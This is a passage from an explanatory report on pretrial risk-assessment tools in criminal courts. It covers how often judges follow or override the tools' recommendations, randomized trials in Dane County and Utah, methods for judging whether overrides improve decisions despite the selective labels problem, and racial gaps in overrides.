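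Agreement rates for judges who received a tool's recommendation are easy to confuse with rates for those who did not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write in their review that judges who received the PSA in the Dane County trial followed it 70% of the time, but Ben-Michael and colleagues' table gives 69.9% as the agreement rate for commissioners who did not receive it.

The overall release rate can also be misleading. During the trial's first year, commissioners ordered 705 signature bonds in each group, out of 943 cases without the printout and 948 with it. In an early analysis of those cases, Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA had little overall impact on decisions. Yet commissioners agreed with the recommendation more often when they had the printout, because it moved decisions in both directions. When the recommendation was a signature bond, they ordered one in 85% of cases without the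 printout and 89% with it. When the recommendation was cash bail, they set bail in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. Neither change is certain on its own, but together they show how a tool can change individual decisions while the totals stay the same. A county that checks only whether its jail population or release rate has changed would miss this.

### Agreement rates from ordinary court records

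Most published agreement rates come from courts that show the tool to every judge, so they can't be compared with rates for judges who don't see it. The largest recent example is from New York City, where the Release Assessment estimates how likely someone is to attend every court date. It can recommend release on recognizance, recommend against it, or suggest that the judge consider all options. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared these recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 arraignments between 2021 and 2023.

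| Charge | Tool recommended release on recognizance | Judges granted it, all cases | Judges granted it when recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% |
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 78% | 83% |

The figures in the last column are only a few points higher than the figures beside them, so they are weak evidence that judges trust the tool with misdemeanors and distrust it with violent crime. Judges "followed" 83% of the release recommendations for misdemeanors, but they released 78% of everyone charged with a misdemeanor. The law also affects these rates, since New York's bail reform left virtually all violent felonies open to bail but put more limits on it for lesser charges. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the alignment may be "largely coincidental" and that judges may not be considering the assessment at all.

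Their comparison of boroughs shows that lenient judges can appear to be following a tool. For nonviolent felonies, judges in the Bronx granted release on recognizance in 72% of the cases where the tool recommended it, compared with 39% to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Bronx judges were also the most likely to grant it when the tool recommended against it. This is most likely because they release more people charged with these offences, whatever the tool recommends.

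The agreement rate also depends on whose recommendation the analyst counts. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) studied 8,486 cases from a large county in the southeastern United States and found that judges adhered to the release recommendation in 53% of them. The county's table, like other recent PSA tables, had no box for detention. The recommendations in the study came from pretrial services officers, who could add a recommendation of their own. The officers recommended detention in 78% of cases, even though about three-quarters of the defendants had failure-to-appear scores of 3 or less.

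The judges released most people anyway. Of the 3,987 decisions that went against the officers, 3,635 were releases. Many of those judges may have been closer to the PSA's table than the officers were, so the 53% doesn't show that judges reject the PSA in nearly half of all cases. A county that wants to know whether judges follow its table has to record the table's recommendations separately from its staff's.

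Asking judges whether a tool influences them is no substitute for a comparison group. Bechtel and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of courts that use the PSA, in which 80% of judges said it always or often informs their release decisions. The trials found that showing judges the PSA changed the outcome in roughly one case in 17 or 18, after allowing for any judges who reacted against it. Both findings can be true, because a judge may read the printout every time, find that it supports what she already planned to do, and truthfully say that it informed her.

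### What the Dane County trial changed and what it did not

The Dane County trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the researchers then followed defendants for two years. Danser and colleagues report that the printout shifted judges' decisions toward the recommendations by a modest but statistically significant amount. They illustrate this with defendants whose new-arrest score was 5, the second-highest level.

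| Decision for defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 23% | 25% |

The 13-point fall in signature bonds is much larger than the overall rise in agreement because it covers defendants whose printouts gave a clear warning. Most of those decisions moved only one step, to bail of $500 or less. The published Utah comparison has only two categories, so it would not record a change if a judge lowered a defendant's bail after seeing the PSA.

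In their interim report on the first year, Greiner and colleagues also found that the printout made decisions more consistent. The type and amount of bail varied less among cases with the printout than among cases without it, an effect they describe as strong. A county may value similar bail for people with similar records as an end in itself. But consistent decisions aren't necessarily good ones, since commissioners can be consistently too harsh.

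The tool had no measurable benefit or harm for the county. Police arrested 27% of defendants for a new offence in the cases without the printout and 28% in the cases with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers also found no significant change in missed court dates, new violent arrests, days in jail before the case ended, or their measures of racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the PSA did not sort people well by risk in Dane County, where missed court dates rose only modestly with the score. They call this evidence suggestive but "not conclusive", with good reason, because the comparison leaves out everyone who stayed in jail throughout (the selective outcomes problem). If commissioners kept the riskiest high scorers in jail, the high scorers who got out would look safer than high scorers as a whole.

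The other explanation is that bail deters hardly anyone. The researchers used recent statistical methods to estimate that about 5% of people would misbehave after a signature bond but behave after, for example, low cash bail. The other 95% would act the same way whatever the commissioner decided. If that is correct, even a perfect risk score could not have improved the results much, because the bail decision has so little influence on what people do.

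The researchers call both explanations their current best guesses and are checking whether the same patterns appear in their trials elsewhere. It matters which one is right, because a county can replace a weak score with a better one, but no score will help much if cash bail does not change behaviour. In that case the county would do better to try something that does, such as reminders or help with transport to court.

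The null result may also reflect how few decisions the printout changed. In the first year, it changed the choice between a signature bond and cash bail in about 5.6% of cases on balance. If 5% of the people affected were deterrable, the changes could have altered the behaviour of about three defendants in every thousand. Some of the changes were towards leniency, which would offset part of the benefit. A trial would need hundreds of thousands of cases to detect a difference of three in a thousand.

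A tool's influence on decisions is much easier to measure than its effect on crime. About 1,000 cases in each group give a good chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 70% to 75.6%, and Dane County had nearly that many within a year. With the same number of cases, a difference in new arrests would have to reach about four percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. A mid-sized county can therefore find out fairly quickly whether its tool influences judges, but the same trial is unlikely to show whether the tool prevents crime. Researchers have separately tried to assess whether the changed decisions were better, by re-analysing the Dane County data and by applying a framework based on "triage scores" to the Utah data.

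### When one commissioner decides with and without the tool

Random assignment makes the defendants in the two groups comparable, but it cannot stop a judge from applying what he learns in one group to the other. In Dane County, the same commissioners heard cases with and without the printout, often in a single session. After seeing a few hundred printouts, a commissioner would know that a pending charge and a recent missed court date raise the scores. He could use that knowledge in the odd-numbered cases, which came without a printout. Decisions in the two groups would then be more alike, and the measured effect of the printout would be too small.

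The error could also be in the opposite direction. A commissioner who knows that researchers are studying the printout may give it more attention than he would in an ordinary year. He may also read it carefully because he gets it only half the time, and might start to skim if he got one for each of the 30 people on the list.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to show how the design of a trial can distort its results. The paper simulates several judges, divides the cases with the PSA among them, and replaces some of the original decisions with the PSA's recommendation to represent judges who respond to it differently. It then measures how far the estimated effect moves from the one in the original data. Because the judges are simulated, the paper cannot establish how much distortion there was in Dane County.

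A county could avoid the carry-over by giving the tool to some judges and not others. But it would then be comparing a few judges who differ in many other ways, and a county with three commissioners could learn almost nothing. A county could instead provide the tool only in randomly chosen weeks, which at least keeps cases with and without it out of the same session.

The two trials also measured slightly different things. In Dane County, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer received the printout whenever the commissioner did, so part of its effect may have come through their arguments. A prosecutor who sees a low score might ask for less. In Utah there was no hearing, so the effect came only from the judge reading the PSA. Their very similar results are somewhat reassuring, but two places are too few to conclude that six points is typical.

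### Differences between judges

The average rate at which judges follow a tool can hide large differences between them. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) measured how often individual judges follow a recommendation to release in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study from the research institute RAND. 15% of judges did so less than 40% of the time, while 22% did so more than 70% of the time. The area a judge represents, their age and their previous occupation all helped to predict the rate, but half of the variation was unrelated to anything the researchers knew about the judges.

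Some of that variation may be chance. If a judge whose true agreement rate is 55% handles only 20 cases with a release recommendation, her observed rate could easily be 40% or 70%. A court that ranks its judges by agreement rate should first check how many cases each rate is based on.

These rates also have the same weakness as the ones from the Bronx. When the recommendation is always to release, you can't tell from the rate whether a judge is following it or is simply lenient. In the RAND study, judges with high rates released more than three times as many defendants as those with low rates, and some of the judges with high rates may never have looked at the tool.

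The most important result is that defendants assigned to the two kinds of judge had the same recidivism rate. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the judges who follow the recommendations less often followed them more, more people could go free without making the public less safe. This would be strong evidence if cases were assigned at random, because both kinds of judge would then see the same mix of defendants. RAND's summary does not name the jurisdiction or explain how cases were assigned. If judges take cases from the areas they represent, those who follow the recommendations more often may simply serve places with less crime. The finding supports running a trial, which is still needed as long as the assignment method is unknown.

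Courts can use the spread between judges to decide which judges to follow up with. In a court where most judges release 60% of the people whom the tool recommends releasing and two release 30%, general training for everyone would be a poor use of time. It would be better to find out what those two see in the files, or whether they read the tool's printout.

### What studies without random assignment add

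Randomized trials of risk tools are rare. *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Post-Conviction Placements* (Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 22 studies, found by searching 13 databases, that compared people assessed with a tool to people who were not. The studies covered more than 1.4 million people, but only one used random assignment. Seventeen compared the same place before and after it adopted a tool. Thirteen concerned young people in the juvenile system, so the findings may not fully apply to adult bail.

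At first sight, the results are more encouraging than those of the trials. About two-thirds of the studies found that courts locked up fewer people after a tool was introduced. When Viljoen and colleagues pooled the studies that gave enough detail, the odds ratio was 0.63 for any kind of custody and 0.52 for detention before trial. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Viljoen and colleagues describe 0.52 as making detention about half as likely, but the reduction is smaller when detention is common. In a court that detains half of its defendants, an odds ratio of 0.52 would lower the rate to 34%.

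There are good reasons to doubt that the tools caused all of this. Viljoen and colleagues judged that 13 of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias. Most studies did not check that the people assessed with the tool resembled those assessed without it, and few accounted for the nationwide fall in US incarceration. Several studies evaluated a tool introduced as part of a larger programme to reduce youth detention, so the rest of the programme might have caused any reduction.

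In Dane County, a before-and-after study would have mixed the effect of the PSA printout with the effects of other changes. According to Greiner and colleagues, the county shortened the time between arrest and first hearing ten months before it introduced the PSA. Before and during the trial, it also cut back on drug testing, sent more text-message reminders of court dates and replaced some arrests with citations. In the trial, these changes affected odd-numbered and even-numbered cases alike.

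After Viljoen and colleagues removed the studies with a serious risk of bias, nine remained, of which five found reductions in custody. The pooled effect was no longer statistically significant. They rated the strength of the evidence that tools reduce custody as low, on a scale of high, moderate, low and insufficient. The loss of significance doesn't show that tools have no effect, because fewer studies give a less precise estimate. Most of the remaining pooled data concerned decisions after conviction, so the review provides little evidence about whether the large effect on pretrial detention would hold up in better research.

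The older studies can still help show what might make an effect larger or smaller. In one multi-site study of juvenile courts, the share of young people sent into custody fell from 46–47% to 31–33% in some places after they adopted a tool, but rose from 8% to 21% in another. Extreme rates tend to move back towards the average on their own, which may explain some of this. But the pattern also fits the trials, in which the recommendation moved Utah's judges towards release and made Dane County's commissioners stricter with people who had high scores. Before adopting a tool to reduce its jail population, a county should run a few hundred past cases through the proposed table. If the table's recommendations are harsher than its judges' decisions, the tool may well increase the jail population.

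The studies also suggest that early effects can fade. In Kentucky, an initial rise in releases shrank as judges returned to their old habits. In Philadelphia, a tool at first led to more releases of low-risk defendants, but as the political climate changed, judges began to override it very often and detention rose again. An evaluation that stops after six months could therefore measure an effect that later disappears.

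Later reviews reach broadly similar conclusions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Their review was not systematic and relies heavily on the Dane County trial. They also summarise *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments* (2024), a systematic review of 21 articles about whether tools affect racial and ethnic groups differently. It found little evidence that they do, but also reported a shortage of good studies.

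A court that cannot randomize can improve on a plain before-and-after comparison by having staff compute the score and recommendation in every case for several months before the launch, without showing them to anyone. This measures how often judges agree with the recommendations without seeing them. The court can then subtract that rate from the agreement rate after the launch, separately for each kind of recommendation. Other changes at the same time, such as a new chief judge or a notorious crime, could still distort the comparison, so the court should avoid launching the tool alongside other reforms.

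## Working out whether overrides improve decisions

Suppose Daniel Cole cannot pay the $1,000 bail that the commissioner set against the tool's recommendation. He stays in jail until his case ends, so he cannot miss court or steal another car. If he would have come to every hearing, the override was a mistake, but no record will show it. If the commissioner instead releases someone against the recommendation and that person misses court, the clerk records a warrant.

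A county that counts failures after overrides will therefore find some among the lenient overrides and hardly any among the harsh ones, and it may conclude that its judges are too lenient. This distortion comes from the selective outcomes problem, which computer scientists call the selective labels problem.

This problem arises wherever a decision also determines what people can observe afterwards. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether software could improve on its loan officers. Repayment records showed who was right when an officer had approved a loan that the software would have refused. But if an officer had refused a loan that the software would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

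Comparing how defendants later behaved does not solve the problem. Imai and colleagues report two-year rearrest rates from the Utah trial for defendants whose judges had seen a recommendation of release on recognizance. The rate was 11.8% for those the judges released and 14.8% for those given cash bail. The judges may have spotted the riskier people, but cash bail itself could also have affected the rate. Some defendants given cash bail spent part of the two years in jail, where they could not be arrested, and others may have got into trouble because they lost a job when they were jailed. We can't tell from these figures what they would have done if the judge had released them.

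Another shortcut is to assume that people in jail would have behaved like released people with the same score. This fails whenever the judge had a good reason for treating them differently. Suppose the commissioner jails Cole because he gave a false name, and releases others with the same scores who gave their real names. The behaviour of those released is a poor guide to how Cole would have behaved.

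### Learning from lenient judges

If a court assigns cases more or less at random, researchers can use differences between judges to get around the problem. Some of the people a lenient judge releases will closely resemble the people a strict judge jails, and the lenient judge's records show what the released people did.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this idea in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise in their review. They trained a machine-learning model to predict misconduct and compared decisions based on its predictions with those of bail judges. They chose bail because the law required these judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. This reduces the omitted payoff problem, which is that judges may also have other aims, such as punishment.

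The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk, not just more of the riskiest. In simulations, using the model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without more jailing, or jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people who faced minor charges and jailing low-risk people who faced serious ones. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their general habits without their day-to-day inconsistency.

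Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges value, and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing the judges' decisions with a model's was clearly better where those mistakes occurred, but doing so in every case was better only under some views of how to weigh crime against jail.

Both studies compared judges with models the judges had never seen, so neither could show what happens when judges have a tool and override it.

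### Comparing a judge with the tool at the same release rate

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied such overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city that has had a pretrial tool since the mid-2000s. The tool gives defendants one score from 1 to 6 for their risk of missing court and another for their risk of a new arrest, and it recommends detention for anyone with a new-arrest score of 6. Judges get a report with the scores, the recommendation and some private information, such as the defendant's address and a detailed description of the charges. They usually decide from this report before a video hearing, which lasts less than five minutes.

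The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release, 54% of recommendations to detain, and 18% of recommendations overall.

A judge may override because she wants fewer people released, or because she disagrees with the tool about who is risky. To isolate the disagreement about risk, Angelova and colleagues move the tool's cut-off until it would release the same share of defendants as the judge. They then calculate:

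**judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate**

Both rates are shares of the people released. A positive result means the judge's choices lead to more misconduct than the tool's would, and a negative result means they lead to less.

The table below shows how this works, using invented numbers for 100 defendants, with 20 at each of five score levels. Each judge's column gives the number of people released and, in brackets, how many of them miss court or are rearrested.

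| Tool's score | Would get into trouble if all were released | Judge Adams | Judge Baker | Judge Cruz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 20 | 20 (0) | 20 (0) | 20 (0) |
| 2 | 2 of 20 | 20 (2) | 10 (1) | 20 (2) |
| 3 | 4 of 20 | 20 (4) | 20 (4) | 10 (1) |
| 4 | 6 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 (0) |
| 5 | 8 of 20 | 0 | 10 (4) | 0 |
| **Misconduct rate** | | 6 of 60, 10% | 9 of 60, 15% | 3 of 60, 5% |
| **Tool's rate at 60 releases** | | 10% | 10% | 10% |
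| **Difference** | | **0** | **+5 points** | **−5 points** |

The tool recommends releasing everyone with a score of 4 or lower. Judge Adams prefers fewer releases, so she releases only the 60 people with scores of 3 or lower, which makes 20 harsh overrides. She ranks people by risk in the same order as the tool, so her result is zero. Judge Baker also releases 60 people, but she jails ten with a score of 2 and releases ten with a score of 5. Judge Cruz has private information that lets her identify which people with scores of 3 and 4 are likely to behave.

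Without the adjustment for release rates, Baker would look as good as the tool. The tool's actual recommendations would release 80 people, of whom 12, or 15%, would get into trouble. Baker's rate is also 15%, but only because she jails 20 more people.

In real data, the second column of the table is incomplete because nobody knows what the people in jail would have done. Angelova and colleagues fill the gap in three steps:

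1. They choose a score cut-off and estimate how much misconduct there would be if everyone at or below it went free. They plot each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate among the people whom the judge released. A judge who released all of them would supply the answer directly. Otherwise, the researchers extend the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%. This is reasonable because judges who work the same kind of shift get cases almost at random.
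2. They repeat this for other cut-offs. The result is an estimate of the tool's misconduct rate at every release rate from just under 70% to 100%.
3. They subtract the tool's rate from each judge's rate. Then they estimate what share of judges are truly above or below zero, allowing for the luck involved in small caseloads.

Without the trend across judges, the researchers could have concluded only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the tool. Those limits come from assuming either that everyone in jail would have behaved if released or that nobody would have.

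### What the overrides did

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool would have done at the same release rate, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same main results in the 2025 version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

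Among the people whom judges released, 15.9% missed court or were rearrested. If the city had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have missed court or been rearrested. Choosing people to release at random would produce that rate however many were released, so the judges were on average releasing slightly riskier people than random selection would.

This doesn't mean that releasing everyone would reduce crime. Judges released 83% of defendants, and about 13 in every 100 of all defendants, including those detained, got into trouble. If the city had released everyone, the number would have been nearly 15.

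The finding about chance is also much less certain than the finding about the tool. Given the margin of error, the share of judges who do worse than a lottery could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 97%, while the share who do worse than the tool is unlikely to be below 78%. The share who do worse than the tool changed little when the researchers looked only at missed court dates, only at new arrests or only at violent ones. It was 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and at least 87% when they extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for any outcome among the remaining defendants.

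Bad luck doesn't explain the results either. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges whose earlier cases suggested a misconduct rate one point worse than the tool's were on average 0.69 points worse than the tool in their later cases.

Cash bail may explain some of the poor results, because the study counts anyone who pays it as released. In this city, a defendant typically has to put down 10% of the amount. If a judge sets bail of $10,000 for two people and only one has $1,000, that person is released, even if he is the riskier of the two. The judge will then seem to have predicted risk poorly, although release depended on who could pay.

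Every judge in the study had the tool, so the study cannot show how they would have decided without it. Their decisions may have been worse than the tool's but still better than the ones they would have made on their own.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a high-skill and a low-skill group to find out why some did better. On average, the high-skill judges had misconduct rates 1.5 points below the tool's, while the low-skill judges were 3.5 points above it. The labels are rough. A judge counted as high-skill unless the estimated probability that she did worse than the tool was at least 90%, so some "high-skill" judges probably do worse than it. The researchers warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to show how well each judge performs, so a court should not use this method to grade its judges.

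The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, so a court cannot identify its best judges by their override rates. Both groups also overrode it for people with similar scores and gave similar weight to facts the tool already counts. For example, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone who was already on probation or parole than someone with the same score who was not.

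The main difference seems to be in private information. The low-skill judges were much less likely than the high-skill ones to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though these facts predicted little about misconduct. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, or for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor such as a threat to a victim, though these facts did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances when deciding whether to set bail.

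The groups also set different conditions. Low-skill judges were 9.9 points more likely to set cash bail for people with the same score. High-skill judges were 12.8 points more likely to order supervision and 9.3 points more likely to order conditions related to drugs or alcohol. If supervision and treatment keep people out of trouble, part of high-skill judges' advantage may come from these conditions as well as from better forecasts.

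The harsh overrides that followed a violent crime by another released defendant seem to have come mainly from low-skill judges. Over the four shifts after hearing such a case, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. The evidence for this difference is only borderline, because each group's estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points. Among all judges, the extra detentions did not measurably reduce misconduct among the people released. Fear of blame for the earlier release is an unlikely explanation, because the judge who heard the violent case was usually not the one who had released that defendant.

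Judges who had been police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. Police work was the only one of eight traits with a statistically significant result. The others included experience, gender, politics and work as a prosecutor. Even if none of the eight mattered, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one significant result, so a court should be slow to conclude that former officers make worse bail judges.

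### Judge, tool or both in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the first-year cases from the Dane County trial to compare three ways of deciding: the commissioner alone, the commissioner with the PSA printout, and the county's recommendations followed automatically. They judge each decision by what the defendant would do on a signature bond. Cash bail for someone who would have behaved is a false positive. A signature bond for someone who misbehaves is a false negative. The total is:

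**error score = share of false negatives + *w* × share of false positives**

The weight *w* is how bad an unnecessary cash bail is compared with a release that goes wrong. If *w* is 1, the two count as equally bad, and the score is the share of wrong decisions.

Nobody can count the false positives, because nobody knows who would have behaved on a signature bond. But random assignment makes it possible to measure how the printout changes them. Imagine 100 defendants in each group:

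| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, behaved | 60 | 62 |
| Signature bond, misbehaved | 15 | 14 |
| Cash bail | 25 | 24 |

Because the groups were random, both should contain about the same number of people who would behave on a signature bond. With the printout, two more of these people got a signature bond, so two fewer must have got cash bail. The printout therefore prevented two false positives and one false negative, although the total number of false positives remains unknown.

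D'Amour shows that a court with a simple randomized trial needs only two figures from each group for this calculation: the share of defendants who were released, and the share who were released and then misbehaved. The method assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the decision. It would fail if commissioners told defendants about their high scores and this frightened them into coming to court.

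In the real data, the printout did not significantly change how often commissioners were wrong, even though it moved their decisions towards the recommendations.

Following the recommendations automatically would have caused significantly more errors than the commissioners made, for both missed court dates and new violent arrests. In particular, it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. The trial had no group in which the recommendations applied automatically, so the researchers could only set limits on how many errors they would cause. When the commissioner ordered a signature bond against a recommendation of cash bail, the researchers could see how the defendant behaved. When the commissioner set cash bail against a recommended signature bond, they could not see how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. These cases made up only 7% to 9% of the total,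 so the limits were narrow enough to support the comparison.

A large language model tested in the commissioner's place also did worse. That analysis dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how current models would do.

Much of the harshness comes from the county's severe table. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule that recommended cash bail whenever either score reached 5. The violence flag, extradition and some serious violent charges triggered that recommendation automatically. Cole's two 4s would have put him just below the threshold. The researchers also searched the trial data for a better rule, but 1,891 cases were too few to find one with reasonable certainty.

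The choice of *w* also matters, especially for violence. About 6% of the defendants (109 of 1,891) had a new violent arrest. If an unnecessary cash bail is as bad as a violent arrest, releasing everyone would be wrong only about 6% of the time, less often than either the commissioners or the recommendations. This assumes that people given cash bail would have behaved much the same without it. Few counties would treat the two as equally bad. One that considers a violent arrest ten times as bad would set *w* at 0.1, which could change the ranking.

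### How both findings can be true

Commissioners in Dane County did better than the recommendations, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their tool. The studies measured different things, so the same judge could do better than a tool on one study's measure and worse on the other's.

In the invented example, Judge Baker releases 60 people, nine of whom get into trouble, and jails 29 who would have behaved. That makes 38 errors if both kinds count equally. Suppose her county has a strict table that recommends releasing only people with scores of 1 or 2. Following it would mean only two failures among the 40 people released, but it would jail 42 who would have behaved, for a total of 44 errors. Baker makes fewer errors than she would by following the county's recommendations. But if the county moved the cut-off so that the tool also recommended releasing 60 people, following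 it would produce 32 errors, six fewer than Baker makes.

Angelova and colleagues compare judges with the tool after moving its cut-off. Ben-Michael and colleagues leave the cut-off where Dane County put it. The places and methods differ in other ways too:

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Built and updated with local cases | PSA, with the same weights everywhere |
| Stricter recommendation | Detention, in 16% of cases | Cash bail, in 36% of cases |
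| Who counts as released | Anyone who got out, including by paying bail | Only people with a signature bond |
| Who decided | 62 judges | Mostly one commissioner |
| Basis of the decision | Usually the written report alone | Documents and both lawyers' arguments |

The last two rows may matter most. Dane County's lawyers can supply facts that the PSA lacks, while prosecutors almost never attend the hearings in the mid-Atlantic city. If judges elsewhere vary as much as they do in that city, the commissioner who held most of Dane County's hearings may also be one of the better ones.

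A court evaluating its own tool should make both comparisons if it can. If judges do better than the recommendations but worse than the tool at the same release rate, the scores are useful and the cut-off is in the wrong place. If judges do better in both comparisons, they probably have information that the tool lacks.

### What if risk is the wrong target?

Both studies judge decisions by what defendants would do if released. Imai and colleagues object that a judge also needs to know what cash bail would change. They divide defendants into four types by whether they would be rearrested after each decision, release or cash bail. The last two columns of the table give an example of how bad each decision might be, where a rearrest after release with no further regret counts as 1.

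| Type | Rearrested if released? | Rearrested with cash bail? | Cost of release | Cost of cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 0 | 1.1 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.7 |

Cash bail helps prevent crime only among preventable defendants. Among backlash defendants it causes crime, perhaps because they lose a job or a home while in jail. A risk score cannot separate these effects because it groups safe and backlash defendants as low risk, and preventable and hopeless defendants as high risk.

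Suppose that two groups of 100 defendants have the same 30% risk of rearrest if released, so an accurate risk score would rate them the same. The first group has 25 preventable defendants, who would be rearrested only if released without cash bail, and five hopeless ones, who would be rearrested either way. The second has five preventable defendants and 25 hopeless ones. It also has ten backlash defendants, who would be rearrested only if given cash bail. Everyone else in both groups is safe. Cash bail for everyone would reduce rearrests from 30 to five in the first group but raise them from 30 to 35 in the second.

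A triage score would estimate how likely a defendant is to be each of the four types, and a judge could then weigh the costs of each decision. The costs in the table follow the paper's formula, with values invented for this example. The cost is 0.2 for cash bail itself and 0.5 for a rearrest after cash bail. The formula also adds a cost for regret when the other decision would have ended without a rearrest. This cost is 0.4 if the other decision was release and 0.2 if it was cash bail. The cost of setting cash bail for a safe defendant is therefore 0.6, the sum of 0.2 for the bail and 0.4 for the regret.

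No one can observe a defendant's type, because each person gets only one decision. The researchers therefore add up the harm from each of the two possible outcomes separately, so they can estimate the average harm from a set of decisions without knowing how many defendants belong to each type. They also have to assume that they can see everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. This is more plausible in Utah than in most places, because judges there decide from a file without a hearing and the researchers obtained the files, including the arresting officers' statements. The assumption would still fail if a judge recognised a defendant's name from an earlier case.

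When the researchers re-analysed the Utah trial in this way, whether judges did better with the PSA depended on the weights the researchers chose. The more weight they gave to the harm of cash bail, the more often decisions with the PSA came out ahead, because the PSA had made Utah's judges more lenient. A small weight on regret also favoured the PSA, but the effect weakened as that weight increased. For some combinations of weights, the researchers could not tell from the data whether decisions were better with or without the PSA.

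They also searched for the best simple decision rule under each set of costs. Accounting for what happens after cash bail could change that rule considerably. For missed court dates, for example, some settings led to much less cash bail than a rule based on risk alone, even though the cost assigned to bail was the same.

The researchers did not build a triage score that a judge could use, and building one may be difficult. If only about 5% of defendants respond to bail, as Danser and colleagues estimated for Dane County, a score would have to pick out a small group whose members nobody can identify with certainty, even afterwards.

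The analysis allows a rearrest after cash bail to be given a lower cost than a rearrest after release, because it may look less bad. This may describe how judges feel, but the victim is no better off. In the example, it gives cash bail the lower cost for hopeless defendants, although bail doesn't prevent their rearrest. A county can avoid this by giving both rearrests the same cost. If it is only choosing between release and cash bail, it can also leave out regret, because, as the paper notes, ordinary costs can then express the same preferences. It should set the costs before anyone sees the results, so that no side in a dispute over the tool can choose costs that support its view.

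## Checking which defendants overrides help or harm

Overrides that make little difference on average can still help one group of defendants and hurt another. Suppose that Daniel Cole is White, and that a Black man with the same record, charge and scores comes before the same commissioner. The tool recommends a signature bond for both men. If commissioners follow that recommendation more often for White defendants than for comparable Black defendants, introducing the tool can widen the racial gap in release, even though it gives equal scores to people with equal records.

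### Equal scores, unequal overrides

In an invented example, 100 White and 100 Black defendants have the same low score, and the tool recommends release without cash bail for all of them. Judges follow the recommendation for 80 of the White defendants and 65 of the Black defendants, and override it with harsher decisions for the other 20 and 35. Whether the tool widened this gap depends on how judges treated similar defendants in each group before they had it.

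| | White defendants released | Black defendants released | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool, in either court | 80 | 65 | 15 |
| Before the tool, Court A | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Before the tool, Court B | 60 | 40 | 20 |

In Court A, the tool helped both groups, but it helped White defendants twice as much, which created a gap between the groups. Court B had identical overrides, but its gap narrowed from 20 points to 15. Override rates alone are therefore not enough to tell whether a tool widened or narrowed the gap.

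The gap in release rates between Black and White defendants can also widen when judges follow every recommendation. If fewer Black defendants than White ones have low scores, fewer will be recommended for release.

Unequal override rates do not prove prejudice, because judges may be acting on information the risk score doesn't include, such as a gun in the police report, that is more common in one group. But the difference affects who is jailed whatever its cause, so a court should check for it before debating judges' motives.

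### Virginia's sentencing tool

The most detailed evidence comes from sentencing. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studies what happened when Virginia gave its judges a risk tool for nonviolent felonies. The state had abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime in the 1990s. To free up prison beds, it aimed to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. It introduced the tool statewide in July 2002 to help choose those offenders.

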